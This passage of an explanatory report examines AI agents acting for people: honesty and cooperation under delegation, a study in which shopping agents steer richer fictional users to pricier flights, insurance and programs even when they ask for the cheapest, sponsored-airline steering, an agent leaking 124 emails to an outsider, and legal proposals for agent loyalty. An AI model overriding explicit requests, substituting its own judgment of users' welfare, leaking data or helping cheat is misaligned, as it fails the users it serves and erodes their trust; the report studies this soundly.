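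The agents weren't especially generous either. Of the agents that players built, 31% always gave 2, the fair share, and 41% mainly made up for what others failed to give. Fernández Domingos and colleagues consider this second pattern mostly selfish when people follow it themselves, since it means letting others contribute first. Only 8% gave nothing.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues think that an agent works as a commitment device, which holds a person to a plan. People who play for themselves often start by giving 2 and then hold back when they think that others are letting them down, while a preset agent can't feel let down. In the earlier bargaining experiments they review, people were just as fair when they wrote down in advance what they would do in every situation as when they programmed an agent, so the planning may have mattered more than the machine.

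### Why the results differ

Tom Lenaerts, who worked on the collective-risk experiment, and Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the die-roll experiment, both co-wrote *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest, but differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement.

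Timing can't be the explanation, because the people who instructed a machine in the die-roll task also did so in advance. The tasks differed in what people could gain by being selfish. In the die-roll task, a higher report always pays more, whatever anyone else does. In the collective-risk task, selfishness often loses money. Suppose the other five players put in 100 units between them. If Ann adds 20 of her 40 units, the group reaches the target and she keeps the other 20. If she adds nothing, she has a one in ten chance of keeping her 40, which is worth 4 on average. Even if Ann were completely selfish, she would choose an agent that gives its share if she expected the others to give 100, so the agent's cooperation doesn't show that she is kind.

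The temptations also come at different moments. A driver or a player in a ten-round game is tempted by a quick gain, or gets angry at a freeloader, during the game, and setting the agent beforehand removes this. A person reporting die rolls has nobody to be angry with. Having to state something false holds them back, and the dial removes that restraint.

The instructions also differed. An agent that always gives 2 follows a precise rule, which is closer to the rules for the die than to the dial, and rules produced the most honest reports of the three ways to instruct the machine. The starting points matter too. When people reported the die for themselves, 95% were honest, so delegation could hardly have improved on that. In the collective-risk task, a third of the human groups failed, which left more room for improvement.

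Even in bargaining, preset agents aren't always fairer. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite trading and negotiation experiments in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are in person. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that dealing with an artificial agent can change, often dramatically, which negotiating tactics people approve of for their representatives. Someone who has just lost to a bluffing agent may therefore instruct their own agent differently.

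An experiment could separate the effects of the task and the instruction. Some players in the collective-risk game would instruct their agents with rules, and others with a dial from "reach the target" to "maximize my earnings". A matching version of the die-roll task would take every extra cent out of another participant's pay. If the dial lowered contributions as much as it lowered honesty, the form of the instruction would be the main cause. If the dial did not lower contributions, the difference would come mostly from what selfishness earns.

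### What people expect of someone else's machine

The people a delegate deals with may judge it by different standards from those they apply to its principal. For *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to rate how appropriate various choices were in two economic games, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Participants earned a bonus for guessing the most common answer, so the ratings describe what people believe others think.

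In a dictator game with £10, an equal split got the highest rating whether a person or a language model divided the money. But for eight of the eleven possible splits, people rated the model's choice as less proper than the same choice by a person. The gap was largest, about 0.2, when the model gave away £4, and it was also about 0.2 for the equal split. So people object partly to a machine deciding at all, and a delegate that copied Ann's $7 to $3 split exactly would look worse than Ann.

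In the ultimatum game, Niszczota and Antoniou found no significant difference in how people judged a model that rejected an offer for its principal and a person who rejected one. People seem to accept a machine that refuses a bad deal. When a model made the offer, people thought rejecting it was more appropriate than rejecting a person's offer, but only for offers of 6 to 10 out of 10, which favor the recipient. Perhaps refusing a generous offer seems less rude when it comes from a machine, although the machine's principal still loses the money.

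Delegating to a machine can also reduce the blame for a failure. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), people could delegate a task that affected others, and those who had delegated to a machine that failed were treated more generously than those who had failed themselves. This gave people a reason to delegate to a machine that they didn't have with a human agent. But only 41 of 73 delegated to a machine, compared with 35 of 76 who delegated to a person, and that difference could easily be chance. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people generally thought open delegation was appropriate. They were also about as kind when the other side had chosen to delegate as when the computer had stepped in at random, so delegating isn't offensive in itself.

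These judgments affect whether an honest delegate is worth having. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which people can choose a "moral AI" that cannot cheat. This lets cooperative people prove that they can be trusted, but leaves them open to exploitation by selfish people with unrestricted agents. The selfish earn more and become more common, until nobody uses the moral AI. If people can refuse to deal with unrestricted agents, the model also has an outcome in which everyone adopts the moral AI and the cooperative lose nothing.

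### Copied, released or added

A delegate that copied people's own conduct would have reported die rolls honestly about 95% of the time. Delegates given rules did so 75% of the time, and delegates set with the dial 15%. Köbis and colleagues assigned people to these conditions at random in the first study, so the gap doesn't come from dishonest people choosing to delegate. The programs had no selfish motives of their own. Delegation probably let people act on a wish for the money that most resist when they have to state the false number themselves. The collective-risk and driving experiments suggest that delegation can also help people set aside an impulse, such as the urge to punish a freeloader, and follow a plan they prefer.

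Language models' compliance adds to this, though in a narrower way. GPT-4 was honest when people asked for honesty, but it complied with requests to cheat that a human agent would have refused. This roughly doubled the number of full-cheating requests that succeeded. Whether current models would do the same is unknown.

So Ann's twin and her delegate could give different answers and both be faithful to her. A twin built from her ten reports would report a 3 as a 3, while a delegate she had set to maximize profit would report a 6. In the dial condition, participants saw the altered reports only after the program had produced them. A useful experiment would show people the false numbers first and ask whether to send them. If honesty rose from 15% to around 75%, the level under explicit rules, that would suggest that most of the extra cheating with the dial depended on people not having to see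 the false numbers.

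## Personal agents that can use what they know against the user

In the die-roll experiments, the machines mostly did what their principals asked, which harmed someone else. An agent can also fail its own principal. The weaker Claude agents in Project Deal did this by bargaining badly, but an agent may also use detailed information about a person to recommend something the person didn't ask for.

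*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could look through a user's profile and inbox before recommending a purchase. Most of the agents recommended more expensive options to richer users than to poorer users who had made exactly the same request. Some did this even when the user had asked for the cheapest option.

### Thirty-two users named Alex

The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighborhood. Each attribute was either favorable or unfavorable, and the users covered every combination, so every rich Alex had a poor counterpart who was otherwise identical.

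Each agent had to recommend five options from a fixed list of 200. One list contained flights from Denver to Chicago that cost $91 to $883, and another contained health insurance plans that cost $85 to $1,350 a month. The third contained doctoral programs in computer science, which ranged from paying the student $20,000 a year to charging $61,000. Prices never changed, so an agent could affect what the user paid only through its recommendations.

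Users made four kinds of request. For flights, they said "Find me a flight", asked for the cheapest, asked for the most comfortable, or set a price limit of $200. The researchers also varied what the agent could learn about the user. Some agents learned nothing, some had the whole profile in their instructions, some could look up one attribute at a time, and others could open up to ten emails. In some runs the researchers blocked one attribute or limited the number of emails. They did about 325,000 runs on 13 models: four from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, three Claude models, three Gemini models and three open-weight Qwen models.

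The main measure is the gap between the average price of the options recommended to the 16 rich users and to the 16 poor ones. It doesn't measure harm, because the users were fictional and couldn't report being worse off. Priyanshu and colleagues also acknowledge that richer people may prefer a better seat, and they treat a recommendation as clearly against the user only when it departs from an explicit request.

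### The size of the gap

The table covers runs in which the agent could look up all five attributes, averaged over the four kinds of request.

| Model | Runs in which it looked up the user's finances | Flight gap | Insurance gap, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | $92 | $122 |
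| GPT-5-nano | 87% | $13 | $56 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 30% | $14 | $17 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every category with usable results. For doctoral programs, the gap reached about $3,800 a year. Larger models weren't safer. GPT-5-nano, one of the smallest, usually looked up the user's finances but made little use of them.

Richer users did get something for the extra money, including more nonstop flights and better cabins, insurance with lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer does), and higher-ranked programs. Agents with personal information recommended flights that were $85 more expensive for rich users and $51 cheaper for poor ones, compared with agents that knew nothing about the user.

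The urgency of a request had little effect on prices. Each request came with one of five reasons, such as planning ahead for next year or needing to decide soon, and these reasons explained only 0.1% to 0.2% of the variation in prices, compared with up to 37% for the users' profiles.

Blocking the financial attribute nearly closed the flight gap, to between −$11 and $17 depending on the model. This is weaker evidence for privacy controls than it seems, because with that attribute hidden, a rich Alex and the matching poor Alex look identical to the agent, and any remaining gap can only be chance. In real life, people's jobs and neighborhoods reveal a lot about their income, so hiding Ann's bank balance would protect her less. Blocking her job might even backfire, since the insurance gap for GPT-5.5 rose from $122 to $171 a month when the model couldn't see employment. The researchers suspect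 that it gave more weight to the financial data it still had.

Emails also revealed whether users were rich or poor. A message about taxes mentioned capital gains of $847,000 for a rich user and wages of $31,400 for a poor one. With the full inbox, the flight gap was on average about a third as large as with the profile. But Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of $175 when it could open only two emails and $91 when it could open all ten. When limited to two, it chose both financial emails in 97% of runs, and reading the others seems to have diluted their effect.

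The study is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed. OpenAI says the version the researchers tested differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News' *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*.

### Asking for the cheapest flight

When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $128 to poor users and $336 to rich ones. The lowest price on the list was $91, but the model had to name five flights. The five cheapest can't average more than $128, so the flights recommended to rich users averaged at least $208 more than the best answer. The models seldom mentioned weighing anything besides cost.

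The same request, for the cheapest flight, produced a gap of $21 with GPT-5 and $20 with Claude Opus 4.8, although Opus had the largest gap overall. If this breakdown covers the same runs as the table, Opus's gaps on the four requests add up to 4 × $198 = $792. The cheapest-flight request accounts for $20 of that. The request with a price limit accounts for at most $109 if Opus respected it, since flights under $200 can't differ by more than that. The other two requests must then have had gaps averaging at least $330. Opus mostly followed a clear instruction to save money, but made large assumptions based on the user's income when the user left the price open or asked for comfort.

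The request for comfort deserves more attention than the researchers give it. Even when a poor user stated a preference for the most comfortable flight, the agents recommended cheaper flights than they did to a rich user. They may have been protecting the poor user's budget, though nobody had asked them to.

A price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of this is arithmetic, as the $109 shows, but "under $200" also leaves an agent less to interpret than "cheapest". Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that some models read "cheapest" as cheap for someone with this much money.

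### Knowing what Ann wants, serving it, and looking after her

Suppose that Ann earns a lot and asks for the cheapest flight. She could fly for $91 with a stop and a late arrival, for $240 nonstop, or for $601 in business class. If she saw the list, she would take the $91 flight. Four agents might respond like this:

| Agent | Flight it predicts Ann would choose | Flight it recommends |
|---|---|---|
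| Serves her choice | $91 | $91 |
| Misjudges her | $601 | $601 |
| Overrides her for another goal | $91 | $601 |
| Puts her welfare first, as it sees it | $91 | $240 |

An agent that misjudges her preference and one that overrides it recommend the same flight, so we can't tell from the price alone which one she has. If Gemini read "cheapest" as relative to income, it misunderstood her. Researchers could check by giving the same model the same profile and asking it to predict which flight she would choose, as a digital twin would. If it predicts the $91 flight but recommends the $601 one, it has predicted her preference correctly and isn't acting on it.

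An agent can serve a preference while knowing almost nothing about the person. A program that sorts flights by price would perfectly satisfy a request for the cheapest flight, but it would be useless as the person's digital twin. In Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals*, Niloofar Mireshghallah, one of the researchers, says that when she asks for the cheapest flight, being able to afford more shouldn't change her goal.

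An agent that knows a user's preferences and tries to serve them may still fail if it has false information about the options. *Sell Me This Stock* replayed 23-turn investment conversations on eight models, once with correct market data and once with manipulated data. With the manipulated data, the recommendations contradicted the user's stated risk tolerance in 65% to 99% of turns. The usual quality scores hardly changed, because they measure whether a stock is relevant, not whether it is too risky for the user.

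The health insurance plan a user asks for may not be the best one for her welfare. Suppose Ann asks for the cheapest plan. One costs $85 a month with a $9,000 deductible, and another costs $285 a month with a $1,000 deductible. If she needs $8,000 of treatment that year, and each plan pays everything above its deductible, she would spend $1,020 + $8,000 = $9,020 with the first and $3,420 + $1,000 = $4,420 with the second. If she stays healthy, the first plan saves her $2,400. An agent concerned with her welfare would consider her health before her income. Steering by income could do the most harm to poorer users, who tended to get the higher deductibles and are the least able to pay them.

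The harder question is who decides what is good for Ann. Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is Your Agent*, argues that standard principal-agent theory wrongly treats the principal as a single self. Ann may regret choosing the $91 flight on Sunday when she is in a connecting airport at midnight. More data about her wouldn't tell the agent whether to serve the Ann who chose the flight or the Ann who regrets it.

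This makes it hard to guess what an instruction to act in the user's best interest would do. Priyanshu and colleagues write in their introduction that agents went wrong despite such an instruction, but they describe using one neutral system prompt in the runs and never compared it with another. A best-interest instruction might even widen the gap, since a model could reason that a rich traveler is better off in business class. A better test would compare that instruction with one to follow the request exactly and use personal information only where the request depends on it.

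The economists Fudenberg and Liang model theoretically how much an AI system should know about the people it makes recommendations for. More information increases the benefit from a system with the right goal and the harm from one with the wrong goal. In their medical example, the designer should reveal attributes that identify rare groups with a great need for treatment and leave everyone else indistinguishable. For flights, the designer might tell the agent when a user has very little money and say nothing about anyone else's income.

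### What a human agent would owe

A human adviser who knows a client's finances could also exploit the client. The law calls people in this position fiduciaries and requires them to be loyal, because clients can't easily check an expert's work. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) lists doctors, lawyers and investment advisers as examples.

American agency law, which covers people who act for others, imposes a similar duty. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, summarizes the law as requiring an agent to act only for the principal (the person represented), take no secret profit, keep information confidential, report important facts, work with care, and obey lawful instructions.

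Judged by that list, a human agent who behaved like Gemini would most clearly have failed to obey, and would probably also have failed to report that cheaper flights existed. Priyanshu and colleagues call the behavior "adversarial delegation", but disloyalty is harder to show because nobody in the experiment earned anything from the more expensive ticket.

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* describes an experiment in which researchers used the system prompt to tell 23 models to favor airlines that sponsored the assistant. Sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the others $500 to $699. Eighteen models chose the sponsored flight more than half the time, and users who seemed richer got it more often (64.1% against 48.6%). View from the Wing argues that the models were only following instructions and that richer travelers may like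 the more expensive airline. That is a fair defense of the models, but a travel agent who secretly took such instructions from an airline would clearly be disloyal to their customers.

### Can software be loyal?

Cheong and colleagues argue that current AI agents can't fulfill this duty. Agency law assumes that one principal instructs one agent. With an AI agent, one company may train the model, another host it and a third build the product, and the user can't see the instructions these companies give it. Outsiders can also influence the agent. In one documented case, an agent disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive data after someone other than its owner presented the request as urgent. Cheong and colleagues add that an agent completely loyal to the user could be dangerous because it would drop its safety rules to serve them.

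They also think the usual means of enforcement fails. Legal penalties can't deter an AI agent, and performance pay can't motivate it, because it has no money, reputation or freedom to lose.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, accept that courts shouldn't treat software like a human employee. They propose using agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Penalties matter for people because nobody can redesign a broker's motives, but developers can train a model and restrict what it can do through other programs. Desai and Riedl find that computer science's account of agents omits loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include both in training.

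This answers the point about punishment better than the point about divided control. Riedl and Desai argue in their earlier *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that agents should be loyal except where that would break the law. They think it may be a breach when a developer's own idea of harmlessness deprives the user of a benefit, whereas Cheong and colleagues see the developer's safety rules as a reason not to want undivided loyalty. It is also uncertain whether training can reliably produce loyalty. A plain request for the cheapest flight nearly closed Opus's gap, but some agents in Pan and colleagues' experiments called a price non-negotiable after the user had said it was negotiable.

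Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford, put the duty on the companies instead, which do have assets and reputations to lose. They doubt that existing law already does this, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent directly. They therefore want Congress to impose the duty by statute, starting with fields such as healthcare and finance. Companies would have to:

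- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent;
- not steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests;
- use the data the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user consents to more;
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

These rules would cover the sponsored flights but might miss Gemini's, because Gemini had no sponsor and used the financial data, though badly, on the user's own task. Ann would benefit more from a rule requiring the agent to show the cheapest matching option beside anything more expensive. Genasci Smith and colleagues recognize that enforcement is also difficult, because users can't see the steering and rarely lose enough to sue. They want companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection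 agency. A draft bill by Senator Mark Warner would require providers to register with the commission and would ban agents from benefiting themselves to the user's detriment.

Cheong and colleagues want companies to state, for now, that their agents are not fiduciaries. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives a reason to doubt that such a statement would free companies from fiduciary duties. A company that designs an assistant to seem attentive and invites people to rely on it over months has in effect undertaken to act for them, and fiduciary law often enforces such undertakings even when a contract denies them. Lange also argues that a developer can breach the duty without harming anyone. On that view, a company that profited from steering rich users to business class would still be in breach even if those users were happy with their seats.

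Lange's account applies to assistants that a company hosts and can change. It doesn't settle who has what duties when people run an open model themselves. In the flight experiment, two of the three Qwen models had gaps of $138 and $141, and people can run such models at home, where no company controls the agent's instructions.
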